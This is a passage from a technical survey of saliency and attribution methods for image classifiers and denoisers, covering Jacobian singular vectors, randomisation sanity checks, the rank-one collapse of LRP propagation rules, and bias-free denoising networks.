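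Szymanski and colleagues show this on three photographs. VGG16 misclassified one picture of baseballs as "crayfish" but correctly classified another picture of baseballs and one of crayfish. For each photograph, they display the top three patterns for three of the 1,000 outputs, flipping a pattern's colours where its mixing coefficient is negative. A reader can see whether "baseball" and "crayfish" draw on the same patterns of the misclassified photograph, and in what order. They describe only how the pictures are arranged but don't explain what in the photograph led the network to choose "crayfish". They also show maps from gradients, integrated gradients, LRP and Deep Taylor decomposition, a relative of LRP, and argue that these contain some of the same information but don't break it into components as thoroughly. They don't measure whether the components are the right ones in this part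 of the work.

### Squared gradients in place of the Jacobian

The algebra and the small examples below don't come from Szymanski and colleagues, but they take only a few lines to check. By the definition of the centre, xⱼ − ĉⱼ equals z·ŵⱼ/‖ŵ‖². Putting this into the formula for the contribution gives

νⱼ = z · ŵⱼ² / ‖ŵ‖²

A contribution vector is thus the squared gradient, scaled to sum to one and then multiplied by the neuron's activity. The matrix A is J with every entry squared and every row rescaled, so it differs from both J and J·diag(x).

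Squaring the gradient entries removes their signs. For example, the logits f₁ = 3x₁ − 4x₂ + 10 and f₂ = 3x₁ + 4x₂ + 2 both equal 9 at the input (1, 1). Their gradients are (3, −4) and (3, 4), but their contribution vectors are identical, 9 × (9, 16)/25 = (3.24, 5.76). So x₂ gets a large positive contribution to f₁ even though raising x₂ lowers f₁. The matrix A has only one pattern, (0.49, 0.87), which both outputs share equally. The Jacobian has two singular vectors: (0, 1), with a singular value of 5.66, which moves the logits in opposite directions, and (1, 0), with a singular value of 4.24, which moves them together. Which class wins depends only on x₂, but A does not show this, because x₂ gets the same contribution whether the logit rises or falls with it.

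The same problem affects the picture of the baseballs. A pixel that counts against "crayfish" contributes to that logit just like a pixel that counts for it, so the maps can show where the "crayfish" score is sensitive but not which parts of the photograph support it. The red and blue in the later patterns don't show this either. If a logit is positive, its contributions are all positive or zero, and a blue patch in one pattern only offsets excess red in another.

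The factor z makes the patterns depend on the size of the logits. In the earlier three-output example, with f₁ = 3x₁, f₂ = 3x₁ and f₃ = 4x₂ at (1, 1), A happens to equal the Jacobian, and the top pattern is x₁. Subtracting 3 from every logit leaves the probabilities and the Jacobian unchanged, but the logits become 0, 0 and 1, so the first two rows of A become zero and the top pattern becomes x₂. An output with a logit of zero has no influence on the patterns, however steep its gradient. The method does pass the input-shift test of Kindermans and colleagues, because a shift that the first layer's bias cancels changes neither z nor ŵ. Gradient×input fails this test.

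The formula also determines the character of the first pattern. Every row of A has a single sign, the sign of that neuron's activity. Let q_m be the squared gradient of neuron m, scaled to sum to one. Then AᵀA = Σ_m z_m² q_m q_mᵀ, and since this matrix has no negative entries, the Perron–Frobenius theorem says that it has a top eigenvector without negative entries. That eigenvector is p₁, and it satisfies

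p₁ = Σ_m (z_m² (q_m·p₁) / s₁²) · q_m

No weight in this sum is negative, so the first pattern is a kind of average over the squared-gradient maps of all the outputs. Outputs get the most weight when their logits are far from zero and their maps overlap with the rest. This does not hold for the Jacobian, whose rows have mixed signs and can cancel. If p₁ is positive at every pixel, each later pattern must contain both positive and negative values because it is orthogonal to p₁.

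### Scrambled weights and scrambled labels

An average over all the outputs may reflect the photograph more than anything the network has learned. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, developed the weight and label randomisation tests to detect this kind of problem. They started from the observation that an edge detector, which uses no network, can produce pictures much like some published saliency maps. A viewer may take the outline of a bird as evidence that the network relied on the bird.

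In the weight test, Adebayo and colleagues computed a map on the trained network and again after replacing its weights with random ones. They randomised the weights in a cascade from the output layer down until no learned weights remained, and also one layer at a time. In the label test, they shuffled the training labels and trained a new network until it had memorised more than 95% of them. Such a network does no better than chance on new images, so a method that produces the same maps for it can't be explaining the relation between images and labels. They give the example of CT scans with randomly assigned diagnoses, where an explanation that doesn't change can't have explained the diagnosis.

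The randomisation tests used an Inception v3 classifier trained on ImageNet and smaller networks trained on MNIST digits and on Fashion MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing. They compared maps using Spearman rank correlation, which is 1 if two maps rank the pixels in the same order and about 0 if the orders are unrelated. This correlation was computed on both signed maps and absolute values. The tests also used the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares images patch by patch, and a measure based on the direction of edges.

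The gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed substantially, so both methods passed. Guided backpropagation computes a gradient but sets negative values to zero at every ReLU on the way back. Its maps hardly changed even when all the weights were random, and neither did the maps from combining it with Grad-CAM. With shuffled labels, the guided backpropagation maps changed somewhat but still gave positive relevance to most of the digit.

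With gradient×input and integrated gradients, the bird in the input photograph remained visible in the maps after several blocks of Inception v3 had been randomised. The rank correlation between the original and randomised maps stayed high for absolute values, but for signed values it fell to zero almost as soon as randomisation began. Both methods multiply the gradient by the input or by its difference from a baseline, so even a meaningless gradient leaves the outline of the photograph in the map. The effect is strongest for images like MNIST digits, where the background is zero.

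Adebayo and colleagues also explained why edges can appear without training. Their example is a network with a single 3×3 convolutional filter, a ReLU and a sum over all positions. The gradient at a pixel depends only on which of the nine surrounding units are on. In a uniform area the units are all on or all off, so the gradient is constant and changes only near an edge. This holds for any filter, including a random one. They suggest that something similar may happen in deeper convolutional networks, but they don't prove it.

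### The singular patterns under the same tests

Szymanski and colleagues ran both tests on a small network with two convolutional layers, each followed by max pooling, and two fully connected layers. They trained it on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, and it reached 81% accuracy on new images. They compared its maps with those of an untrained network of the same design and of a copy trained on scrambled labels to 99.8% training accuracy. The score was the average Spearman correlation over 1,000 images. They present the values in a bar chart and describe their order in the text.

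Deep Taylor maps were highly correlated regardless of what the network had learned, because the method multiplies matrices without negative entries. The contribution vectors and the first singular pattern also stayed highly correlated under both the broad and the narrow ranking. Correlations for the second and third patterns fell almost to the level of gradient maps in both rankings, except for the second pattern in the narrow ranking, which did slightly worse and matched LRP.

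Szymanski and colleagues say that the first pattern relates to the mean of the contribution matrix and "seems to be an echo of the input image". The formula for p₁ supports the link to the mean. Whether the pattern echoes the image depends on whether squared gradients follow the photograph in untrained networks too, which the edge argument of Adebayo and colleagues gives reason to expect. If they do, averaging over ten outputs would remove much of what is specific to a class and keep the edges shared by all ten.

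The contribution vectors scored high and the gradients low, probably because the gradient maps kept their signs. For a neuron with positive activity, z·ŵⱼ²/‖ŵ‖² ranks the pixels in the same order as |ŵⱼ|, and Spearman correlation depends only on that order. A contribution vector must therefore get the same score as an absolute-value saliency map, provided that the activity is positive in both networks and both maps treat the colour channels alike. If the gradient maps did keep their signs, this part of the result repeats the split that Adebayo and colleagues found between signed and absolute maps. It doesn't show that contribution vectors contain less information about the network than absolute saliency maps do.

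The good scores of the later patterns are also hard to interpret because the sign of a singular vector is arbitrary. The second pattern of the trained network can match that of the untrained one with a correlation of 0.8 for one image and −0.8 for the next, so the average over many images is close to zero. Szymanski and colleagues mention no sign convention for the broad ranking. In the narrow ranking, each pattern takes the sign of its mixing coefficient, which removes the ambiguity, but the third pattern still scored low. Cancellation therefore can't be the whole explanation, though it may have improved the scores of the second and third patterns in the broad ranking. A change of order could have the same effect, if the second pattern in one network is the third in the other.

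They also compared the singular values of networks trained on real and scrambled labels. For each layer, they measured the share of patterns needed to reach 90% of the sum of the singular values, averaged over 100 images. The share was the same for both in the first layer, but larger for scrambled labels in the fourth and fifth layers. In the output layer, the difference disappeared again. So the spread of the singular values depends on what a network has learned, but not in the output layer, where the class explanations come from.

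### Whether the task decides the result

A method can give similar maps for a trained and an untrained network because both maps are accurate. The digit is the only source of contrast in an MNIST image. If an untrained network responds to the digit for that reason alone, an accurate explanation of either network will highlight it. In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Yona and Greenfeld (2021) make this objection in causal terms: the task affects both the trained network and the test images, so it confounds the comparison between networks.

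They built tasks in which a trained network should use different parts of the image than an untrained one. In the first, they removed the bottom half of 50% of the MNIST digits and trained a network to classify digits as complete or incomplete. In the second, each image contained a digit and sometimes a shape, and they trained one network to identify the digit and another to identify the shape. In the third, each image combined two small ImageNet photographs from different groups of classes, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the photograph from the first group determined the label. A network fine-tuned on these pairs reached about 77% accuracy.

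On all three tasks, guided backpropagation and the plain gradient both gave clearly different maps for trained and untrained networks. For the espresso and the baboon, both methods highlighted only the espresso in the fine-tuned network and both objects in the others. Yona and Greenfeld conclude that the tests give no reason to prefer gradients to guided backpropagation, and that passing them may be too weak a requirement to distinguish between the many existing methods.

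Their evidence consists of example maps, not correlations over a test set. One clear counterexample is enough to refute the claim that guided backpropagation is independent of the network, so the examples suffice for that. They are less useful to someone with an ordinary photograph of a single object, for which the guided backpropagation map looks much the same whether or not the network has been trained. Even if this is because the map is right both times, it doesn't show the user what the network has learned.

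### Noise and leftover structure

*Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022) begins with a contradiction between two kinds of test. On the first 1,000 images of the ImageNet validation set, guided backpropagation and several versions of LRP did poorly in the test that randomised the network's weights. But they clearly beat the gradient, gradient×input and integrated gradients in a test that blurred the highest-scoring patches and measured how far the class score fell. Several of the team had helped to develop LRP, so they had an interest in the outcome, but their main arguments are mathematical and don't depend on that interest.

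One argument concerns noise. SSIM contains the factor

(2σ_AB + C₂) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C₂)

where σ_A² and σ_B² are the variances of two maps within a patch, σ_AB is their covariance and C₂ is a constant. If the maps are unrelated noise, the covariance is zero on average and the factor is small. Binder and colleagues prove that, for fixed patch averages and covariances that aren't negative, nothing scores lower in expectation than a map with zero covariance. Since a low similarity counts as success in this test, a map drawn at random does about as well as a map can. Rank correlation has the same weakness. Gradients of deep ReLU networks are known to look statistically like noise, so some of their success may come from this.

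The other argument is that scrambling the weights from the top leaves much of the network unchanged. If the lower layers don't respond to the surface of a lake, no set of weights above them can make the output depend on it, and a faithful map should leave the lake blank before and after scrambling. Binder and colleagues kept the first 12 layers of VGG16, scrambled the rest five times, and found that the LRP maps retained much of their structure each time. They then scrambled one layer of ResNet-34, a network with skip connections, which carry a signal past a layer unchanged. The 1,000 logits before and after were strongly correlated, so an explanation that changed completely would have been wrong.

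Strongly active units also tend to keep their influence. Suppose two groups have the same number of units, activations in the first are at least ten times as large as those in the second, and the next layer has random weights centred on zero. A theorem in the same paper shows that there is at most about a 3% chance that the first group's contribution is positive and the second group's is at least as large. The bright regions of the last intact layer will therefore usually continue to dominate the output. The theorem covers a single neuron, and the evidence for whole networks is that the observed maps match its prediction.

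Binder and colleagues don't dispute that an explanation should react to the weights, but they conclude that the tests can show only whether scrambling has any effect on the maps and can't rank two methods that both react. They also cite two earlier objections. Sundararajan and Taly showed in 2018 that integrated gradients passes the cascading test if the maps keep their signs, and Kokhlikyan and colleagues found in 2021 that the same method can do very differently on another model or task.

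### Repairs to the test

Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), some of whom had worked on the critique by Binder and colleagues, tried to fix the weight test's faults in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. Their first variant averages each map over 50 slightly noisy copies of the image and scrambles the weights from the bottom layer up. If the good scores of gradients came from noise, averaging should make them worse, and it did. Gradient maps became noticeably more similar across networks, while guided backpropagation hardly changed. But the largest difference in SSIM between any two methods fell only from about 0.38 to 0.34 on VGG16 and from 0.50 to 0.46 on ResNet-18. Either noise accounts for a small part of the original differences, or 50 copies don't remove enough of it.

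The second variant doesn't compare maps pixel by pixel. It measures the complexity ξ of a map by the entropy of a histogram of its values, and the score is the relative increase after all the weights become random:

score = (ξ(after) − ξ(before)) / ξ(before)

This reversed some of the original ranking and put guided backpropagation above the gradient. It is unclear whether the new ranking is more accurate. A map that is already noisy cannot become much more complex, so the score may penalise noisy methods just as SSIM rewards them. Hedström and colleagues included a purely random map as a control, and in some settings it narrowly outranked LRP, Grad-CAM or SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the image.

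They judged the tests by how consistently each one behaved when they disturbed the images or the weights, slightly or severely. A perfect test would score 1. Across 16 combinations of network, dataset and set of methods, the original test never scored highest, but all the scores were between 0.52 and 0.74, and the differences were often within the margin of error. The explanations from all ten methods changed to some extent under randomisation, so all ten methods, including guided backpropagation, pass by the yes-or-no standard of Binder and colleagues.

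Researchers still draw stronger conclusions than the randomisation tests support. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applies the cascading test to maps from an image classifier designed to be interpretable. The similarity after scrambling was low, though higher by Pearson correlation than by rank correlation, and the paper takes this as a sign that the highlighted regions are "indeed what the model sees". Noise would also have scored low, so this conclusion needs evidence that the maps are stable or that the regions matter to the output.

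### Random networks as a null hypothesis

More recent work uses random networks as a statistical control instead of a pass-or-fail check. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its name from a 2009 brain-imaging study, in which researchers put a dead salmon in a scanner, showed it photographs of people, and found apparently significant brain activity using a standard analysis. The paper collects similar results for neural networks and proposes a hypothesis test, in which a researcher computes some measure of the explanation on the trained network and on B random ones, then checks whether the trained network's value stands out from the rest. The smallest possible p-value is 1/(B + 1), so 20 random networks are enough to give a p-value below 0.05.

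This makes the choice of measure explicit, and that choice caused problems in the saliency tests. It also allows other controls, such as shuffled labels, partly trained networks or a single scrambled block, each of which rules out a different way the result could be an artefact. But *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* calls the removal of such artefacts a low bar, because several incompatible explanations may fit the same network equally well, and a comparison with random networks can't distinguish between them. The same problem affects the choice between the SVD of A and the SVD of J, since both matrices come from the same gradients and a comparison with a random network can't show which one to decompose.

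The problem extends beyond saliency maps to sparse autoencoders, small networks that represent a language model's internal activity using a few active features at a time. Researchers often score these features by describing each one in words and checking how well the description predicts where the feature is active. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025), these scores were far closer between trained and randomised models than between either and a noise control. *Position* (2026), a paper on studying how models change during training, cites this finding and that of Adebayo and colleagues as a reason to compare any trained model with its own random starting point.

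### Singular vectors of the plain Jacobian

None of these studies includes a randomisation test on the singular vectors of the plain Jacobian J, though others may. The results for singular patterns can't replace such a test, because the first pattern of A resembles an average map only as a result of squaring, which gives all the entries in a row the same sign. The entries in a row of J can differ in sign.

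Suppose only the last layer is randomised, and let J = WB, where W is the weight matrix of that layer and B is the Jacobian of everything below it. The top singular vector v₁ is the unit direction δ that maximises ‖WBδ‖². If the entries of W are independent with mean zero and variance τ², the expected value of this quantity is mτ²‖Bδ‖², where m is the number of outputs. So v₁ should tend toward the direction that changes the last hidden layer most, and it should vary less between draws as m grows. The gradient of a single logit, however, becomes a random combination of the rows of B and changes with every draw.

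In a cascading test, v₁ could therefore look much less sensitive to the weights than gradient saliency does. If the trained v₁ was already close to the top singular vector of B, scrambling the last layer would barely change it. The new v₁ would still be correct, because it would be the direction that moves the scrambled network's outputs furthest. Like the gradient, v₁ is an exact property of whichever network it comes from, so a high similarity between the vectors before and after scrambling would mean only that the direction depends more on the architecture, the image or the intact layers than on the weights that changed.

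A low similarity would also need careful interpretation. Two random directions in the 3,072 dimensions of a CIFAR-10 image typically have an absolute cosine of about 0.02, so an unstable v₁ would easily pass the randomisation test. A useful test would allow for arbitrary signs and near-ties between singular values, and would also check that the trained network gives similar vectors for slightly different copies of the same image.

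## Relevance propagation rules that give every class the same map

Some relevance propagation rules produce nearly the same map for every class. Sixt and colleagues explained one VGG-16 prediction twice with a popular LRP rule, once for "Persian cat" and once for "King Charles spaniel". After they scaled both maps to between 0 and 1, the L1 norm of the difference was 0.000371. They traced the problem to the matrices that such rules substitute for the Jacobian. The product of these matrices can come very close to rank one.

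### One matrix of shares per layer

An LRP rule divides the relevance of each unit among the units below it. Let P_l be the matrix of these shares for layer l, with one row per unit in the upper layer and one column per unit in the lower layer. In a network with n layers,

map for class c = f_c · (row c of PₙPₙ₋₁⋯P₁)

Relevance propagation is a matrix product of the same form as J = WₙMₙ₋₁Wₙ₋₁⋯M₁W₁, with a share matrix in place of each layer's Jacobian. The basic rule uses the shares aᵢwᵢⱼ/zⱼ. In a ReLU network without biases, these make the map for class c equal to gradient×input, which is row c of J·diag(x).

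The z⁺-rule keeps only the positive contributions and divides each by their sum. Its share matrices have no negative entries, and each row sums to one.

### A network with two units per layer

A small example, again not from a published source, shows what this does over many layers. Each layer has two units, no biases and the same weights, with rows (0.5, 0.5) and (1.5, −0.5). At the input (1, 1), every layer outputs (1, 1), so all the units are on. The weight matrix squared is the identity, so with ten layers the logits near this input are f₁ = x₁ and f₂ = x₂. An explanation should therefore attribute class 1 only to x₁ and class 2 only to x₂.

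The z⁺-rule drops the −0.5 and rescales the rest of its row, so its share matrix has the rows (0.5, 0.5) and (1, 0). The table shows the maps for networks of different depths. Each map is divided by its logit, which is 1.

| Layers | Gradient×input, class 1 | Gradient×input, class 2 | z⁺-rule, class 1 | z⁺-rule, class 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.5, 0.5) | (1.5, −0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) | (1, 0) |
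| 2 | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (0.75, 0.25) | (0.5, 0.5) |
| 4 | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (0.6875, 0.3125) | (0.625, 0.375) |
| 10 | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (0.667, 0.333) | (0.666, 0.334) |

With ten layers, the z⁺-rule assigns two thirds of either logit to x₁. Adding a layer on top replaces each row of the product with a weighted average of the old rows, so the new values can't lie outside the range of the old ones. Here the gap between the two classes halves with every layer. Gradient×input also combines the old rows, but one of its weights is negative, so the new rows can move apart again.

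Sixt and colleagues prove that an infinite product of non-negative matrices converges to a rank-one matrix if the matrices approach a limit that meets two conditions. For matrices of relevance shares, these conditions mean that in the limit every unit passes some relevance down, and any two units pass relevance to at least one common unit below. All the rows of a rank-one matrix are multiples of a single row, so the choice of class can change only the map's scale and sign. Software usually rescales a map before showing it, which removes the difference in scale.

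Real networks have a finite number of layers, and the theorem doesn't show how close they come to a single direction. Sixt and colleagues therefore simulated chains of random matrices with the layer sizes of VGG-16. The non-negative chains converged exponentially fast and, after seven multiplications, gave a single direction up to floating-point precision. Setting half of the entries to zero slowed the convergence only a little.

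The collapse spreads across the image more slowly in convolutional layers than in dense layers, where every unit connects to every unit below. A 1×1 convolution mixes channels but not positions, so the rows become parallel at each position separately, and different positions can still get different amounts of relevance. Overlapping 3×3 filters also mix neighboring positions, which gradually spreads the collapse between them.

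### Which rules collapse

The αβ rule treats positive and negative contributions separately. Its matrix is αP⁺ − βP⁻, where P⁺ contains the positive shares, P⁻ contains the negative shares, and α − β = 1. With α = 1 and β = 0, this is the z⁺-rule, and the theorem applies. *Excitation Backpropagation*, a separately developed method, uses the same rule. *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks* (2017) reports that α = 2 and β = 1 worked well on the image classifier CaffeNet, while α = 1 and β = 0 was more stable on the deeper GoogleNet. Some of that stability may have come from the collapse, since a map that can't vary much will look stable.

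For larger β, the matrices contain negative entries, so the proof no longer holds. Sixt and colleagues still observed convergence at α = 2 and β = 1. At α = 5 and β = 4, convergence was weaker on VGG-16 but considerable on ResNet-50, and the maps were noisier.

Deep Taylor decomposition derives similar rules by expanding each neuron's relevance around a root point, a set of activations at which that relevance is zero. A root point reached by reducing the positive contributions gives the z⁺-rule, which the method uses after ReLUs. The nearest root point gives the w²-rule, which distributes relevance in proportion to squared weights. Szymanski and colleagues' contribution vectors apply the w²-rule to a whole network in one step. Both the z⁺-rule and the w²-rule produce non-negative matrices, so the theorem covers them. *Investigating the fidelity of explainable artificial intelligence methods*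 (2022), which compares explanation methods for geoscience, also notes that Deep Taylor decomposition and the α = 1, β = 0 rule give identical results in ReLU networks.

The theory doesn't rule out the collapse because it hardly restricts the root points. Sixt and Landgraf (2022), in *A Rigorous Study Of The Deep Taylor Decomposition*, prove that if the root points stay constant for small changes in a layer's input, the method reduces to the gradient times the distance from the root. If the root points can vary with the input, they can be chosen to justify any explanation. Sixt and Landgraf also tested four rules on a small untrained network, where a valid root point must lie in the same linear region as the input. No rule met this requirement for all 1,000 random inputs, which is a counterexample even though the network was untrained.

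PatternNet collapses for another reason. It assumes that a layer's input mixes signal with noise, and it replaces each weight vector w with an estimate of the signal's direction:

a = Cw / (wᵀCw)

where C is the covariance matrix of the layer's inputs over a dataset. Multiplying a vector by C is one step of power iteration, a standard way to find the top eigenvector, so all the patterns in a layer tilt toward the same direction. Sixt and colleagues found that the ratio of the first to the second singular value, σ₁/σ₂, was above 6 for almost all the VGG-16 pattern matrices. If the strongest directions of successive layers lined up perfectly, five layers with a ratio of 6 would give a product with a ratio of 6⁵ = 7,776. For PatternNet this may even be desirable, they add, because the method is meant to recover the signal in the data.

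A related method, PatternAttribution, multiplies each pattern elementwise by the original weights. Sixt and colleagues couldn't prove that it must converge. They computed singular values for pairs of neighbouring layers and found that the ratio between these values rose for some pairs, whereas it fell for the plain weights. They had only one set of patterns to examine, so this evidence is weaker than the proof for the z⁺-rule.

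### Measuring the collapse

Their measure, cosine similarity convergence, replaces the relevance at some layer with two random vectors and propagates both downward. It then computes the cosine of the angle between the two results at each lower layer. If the layers in between amount to a rank-one matrix, both results lie along the same line whatever the random vectors were. The ratio σ₁/σ₂ of the whole product would measure the same thing more directly, but finding the singular values of such a large matrix takes a lot of computation.

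Sixt and colleagues applied the measure to a six-layer network trained on CIFAR-10 and to VGG-16 and ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, using 200 validation images with five random vectors each. Apart from the basic rule and DeepLIFT, all the modified backpropagation methods reached a cosine of at least 0.99, though α = 5 with β = 4 converged less strongly on VGG-16. Convergence didn't require a deep network, since the median for the z⁺-rule was above 0.999999 on the six-layer network.

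In convolutional layers, the cosine is computed separately at each position, so a high value doesn't by itself prove that the whole map stays the same. A second test compared maps for the correct class with maps for a random class. Their structural similarity was very close to 1 for the converging methods, which shows that the whole map was nearly fixed, and between 0.4 and 0.8 for the others.

### Why DeepLIFT is an exception

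DeepLIFT compares the network's activations at the input with those at a reference input, such as a black or blurred image, and passes the differences back. Ancona and colleagues show that one version multiplies x − x̄, the difference between the input and the reference, by a modified gradient. The modification replaces the slope of each activation function f with

(f(z) − f(z̄)) / (z − z̄)

where z̄ is the unit's total at the reference. In most of their tests this closely approximated integrated gradients with a single backward pass. It failed on recurrent networks whose units multiply one another's outputs, where the attributions need not sum to the change in the output.

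The version of DeepLIFT that Sixt and colleagues tested tracks positive and negative relevance separately, but its rule for linear layers lets them mix. A negative weight turns negative relevance from the layer above into positive relevance in the layer below, and vice versa. When they removed this exchange and changed nothing else, DeepLIFT collapsed like the other methods, which is good evidence that the exchange prevents the collapse.

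### Singular values as a diagnosis

In the two-unit example with ten layers, the z⁺-rule's relevance matrix, which is a product over the layers, has singular values of about 1.05 and 0.0009, a ratio of about 1,100. Its top right singular vector is (0.89, 0.45), which is the shared map (0.667, 0.333) scaled to length 1. Its SVD would therefore return one dominant pattern that is wrong for both classes. The Jacobian's singular values are both 1, so its SVD correctly favors neither input.

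The SVD can thus detect that an attribution method has lost the distinction between classes, but it can't recover what the rule discarded. A large ratio can also occur without a faulty rule. If J·diag(x) is itself nearly rank one at some input, gradient×input correctly gives similar maps for every class, because the logits respond to the same pattern there. Computing the ratio for both J·diag(x) and the rule's product would show whether the similarity comes from J·diag(x) or from the rule.

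### Correct objects, wrong class

*Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (2020) tests explanations on a network that answers questions about pictures of simple objects, such as cubes and spheres. The objects relevant to each question are known, and the z⁺-rule's maps matched them particularly well, which is evidence in the rule's favor. A later version of the study suggested that the collapse might matter mainly in very deep networks.

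Sixt and Landgraf trained a similar network, which reached 93.47% accuracy, and compared 1,000 maps. The maps did not visibly change when the explanation was for a wrong answer to the same question, but a different question shifted them to other objects. Sixt and Landgraf attribute this to the architecture, which combines each pair of positions in an 8 by 8 grid of image features with a representation of the question. Activations are stronger where the image matches the question, and they affect the relevance map even if the answer does not. The map can therefore mark the right object without explaining why the network answered "cube" rather than "sphere".

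This also helps explain the blurring tests by Binder and colleagues, in which several LRP variants beat gradient methods. In a photograph with one object, a map of that object can identify the patches that matter to its class without containing any information about other classes. Not all their variants were prone to full collapse, since one adjusts β for each neuron according to its positive and negative inputs, so negative relevance can still pass through.

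The loss may be harmless for some uses. Sixt and colleagues mention detecting Alzheimer's disease in brain scans, where local features are predictive and the image contains little evidence for a competing answer.

### Mixing rules by layer

The developers of LRP noticed the insensitivity to class before Sixt and colleagues explained it. *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks* recommends fewer fully connected layers so that relevance stays connected to the predicted concept. Kohlbrenner and colleagues later recommended the basic rule for fully connected layers and an αβ rule for convolutional ones, and reported that the maps then changed with the class. *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (2019), a study of classifiers that rely on artefacts in their training data, applies the basic rule with a small stabilising term near the output, the γ-rule in the middle layers,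 and a rule for bounded pixel values at the input. The γ-rule gives positive contributions extra weight but keeps the negative ones, and it approaches the z⁺-rule as γ grows.

Mixing rules restores some sensitivity to class. On VGG-16, Sixt and colleagues found that combining the basic rule with an αβ rule produced maps that changed when they randomised the weights. But convergence began as soon as the backward pass reached the convolutional layers, so the dense layers could only make coarse regions of the map brighter or darker. Sixt and Landgraf explain that if the last convolutional layer has an 8 by 8 grid, the class can rescale a fixed map in 64 places but can't bring out different details within each place.

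A coarse adjustment may be enough for a user who wants to know whether "cat" or "dog" depends on the left half of a picture, but even that largely fails on ResNet-50. That network averages over all positions just before its single dense layer, so the backward pass gives every position the same gradient vector. These results concern the combination with αβ rules. A small γ leaves more negative relevance in the convolutional layers, and the argument for non-negative matrices doesn't apply to it.

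### Subtracting the other classes

Contrastive LRP, which Gu and colleagues proposed in 2018, computes one map for the chosen class and another for all the remaining classes together. It scales each map to sum to one, subtracts the second from the first, and keeps only the positive values. This resembles centring the rows of the Jacobian, but it operates on the rows of the relevance matrix.

In the two-unit example with ten layers, the difference between the z⁺ maps for classes 1 and 2 is about (0.001, −0.001). After rescaling, it correctly favours x₁ for class 1. This is little evidence that the difference would be correct in larger networks, because with only two inputs and equal totals it can be wrong only in its sign.

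With many inputs, subtraction removes the pattern that all classes share and leaves the weaker ones. If two patterns remain and one is much stronger, the contrastive maps for all classes will again be nearly the same, up to sign, and keeping only positive values leaves two possible maps. If several patterns of similar strength remain, the maps can show real differences between classes. Sixt and colleagues conclude that contrastive LRP doesn't solve the convergence problem, and compare its results to the tiny difference between their cat and dog maps.

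Contrastive Excitation Backpropagation subtracts earlier, in the final dense layer, using a second share matrix calculated from the same weights with their signs reversed. This introduces negative entries and makes the maps more sensitive to class. All the layers below still use the z⁺-rule, so Sixt and colleagues expect this sensitivity to disappear in a network with more dense layers.

### Splitting relevance into subspaces

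Chormai, Herrmann and colleagues (2022), in *Disentangled Explanations of Neural Network Predictions by Finding Relevant Subspaces*, keep the chosen class but split its relevance into several maps. At an intermediate layer, let a be the vector of activations and let c be the vector with entries Rⱼ/aⱼ, the relevance per unit of activation. An orthogonal matrix with blocks U₁, U₂ and so on divides the activation space into subspaces, and the relevance of subspace k is

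Rₖ = (Uₖᵀa)ᵀ(Uₖᵀc)

These values add up to the layer's total relevance. LRP can then pass each one down to the pixels separately.

One of their methods, principal relevant component analysis (PRCA), finds the subspace with the highest average relevance over images of a class. The solution consists of the top eigenvectors of

E[acᵀ + caᵀ]

where E is the average over the data. If c equals a, this is ordinary principal component analysis without centring. PRCA thus ranks patterns much as an SVD does, but for one class over many images, while the SVD of a Jacobian ranks patterns for all outputs at one input. It also works on hidden activations and gets its c from whichever attribution method the user has chosen.

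Disentangled relevant subspace analysis (DRSA) looks for several subspaces that each have high relevance on some images. For VGG16's "basketball" logit, four subspaces produced separate maps of the court, the players' outfits, their faces and the ball.

Chormai and colleagues removed image patches in order of relevance and measured how quickly the class score fell, with lower values meaning a faster fall and a better map. On 50 ImageNet classes with VGG16 and LRP, a map from a single PRCA direction scored 5.36, compared with 5.97 for the full map and 7.92 for ordinary principal components. Chormai and colleagues suggest that the projection removes inhibitory signals that hide mildly relevant features. But PRCA's advantage over the full map isn't general. The full map did slightly better on the newer NFNet-F0 (3.75 against 3.84) and on VGG16 with Shapley values instead of LRP (5.30 against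 5.75).

DRSA's four maps together scored 2.81 on the same VGG16 network. Four random subspaces scored 4.07, so some of the improvement over 5.97 must come from splitting the map or from the modified test, which removes patches from all four maps in parallel. Subspaces chosen from the activations alone, without the model's response, scored 3.20. On NFNet-F0, this simpler method and DRSA both scored 1.96.

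The tests followed the score of one class on images of that class, so they don't measure sensitivity to a second class. The split also cannot restore information lost above the chosen layer, because c has already passed through those layers. The γ-rule, which Chormai and colleagues used for VGG16, avoids the strict form of the collapse. If the z⁺-rule had already made c the same for every class up to scale, any fixed set of subspaces would divide the relevance in the same proportions for "cat" and "dog".

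## Image denoisers, where every pixel is an output

An image denoiser takes a noisy picture and returns an estimate of the clean one. It has one output for every pixel, and no pixel matters more than the others. Explaining one output at a time therefore means picking a pixel or making a separate map for each, which is 1,600 maps for a 40-by-40 picture. The SVD of the denoiser's Jacobian gives one ranked list of patterns for the whole picture.

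Denoisers also avoid some of the problems that classifiers cause for singular vectors. Their inputs and outputs have the same unit. Most denoisers learn by minimising the squared error summed over all pixels, so it makes sense to rank input patterns by the sum of the squared changes they cause. Denoisers also have no softmax to cancel a change that all the outputs share.

### Networks without biases

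*Robust and interpretable blind image denoising via bias-free convolutional neural networks* (Mohan, Simoncelli and colleagues, 2019) writes a ReLU denoiser as f(y) = Jy + b, where y is the noisy image, J is the Jacobian of f at y, and b, the net bias, is also an image. It reports that in standard networks such as DnCNN, a 20-layer convolutional denoiser, b was small at the noise levels used in training. At higher noise levels, b grew very rapidly and denoising failed.

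They then removed every additive constant from the network. Without biases, multiplying a layer's input by a positive number α multiplies its output by α, and ReLU preserves this, so f(αy) = αf(y). Differentiating both sides with respect to α and setting α = 1 gives

f(y) = J(y)·y

The Jacobian now accounts for the whole output. Scaling y doesn't switch any unit on or off, so the straight path from a black image to y stays in one linear region. For any given output pixel, integrated gradients with a black baseline, gradient×input and basic LRP therefore all give the same map, which sums to the pixel's value.

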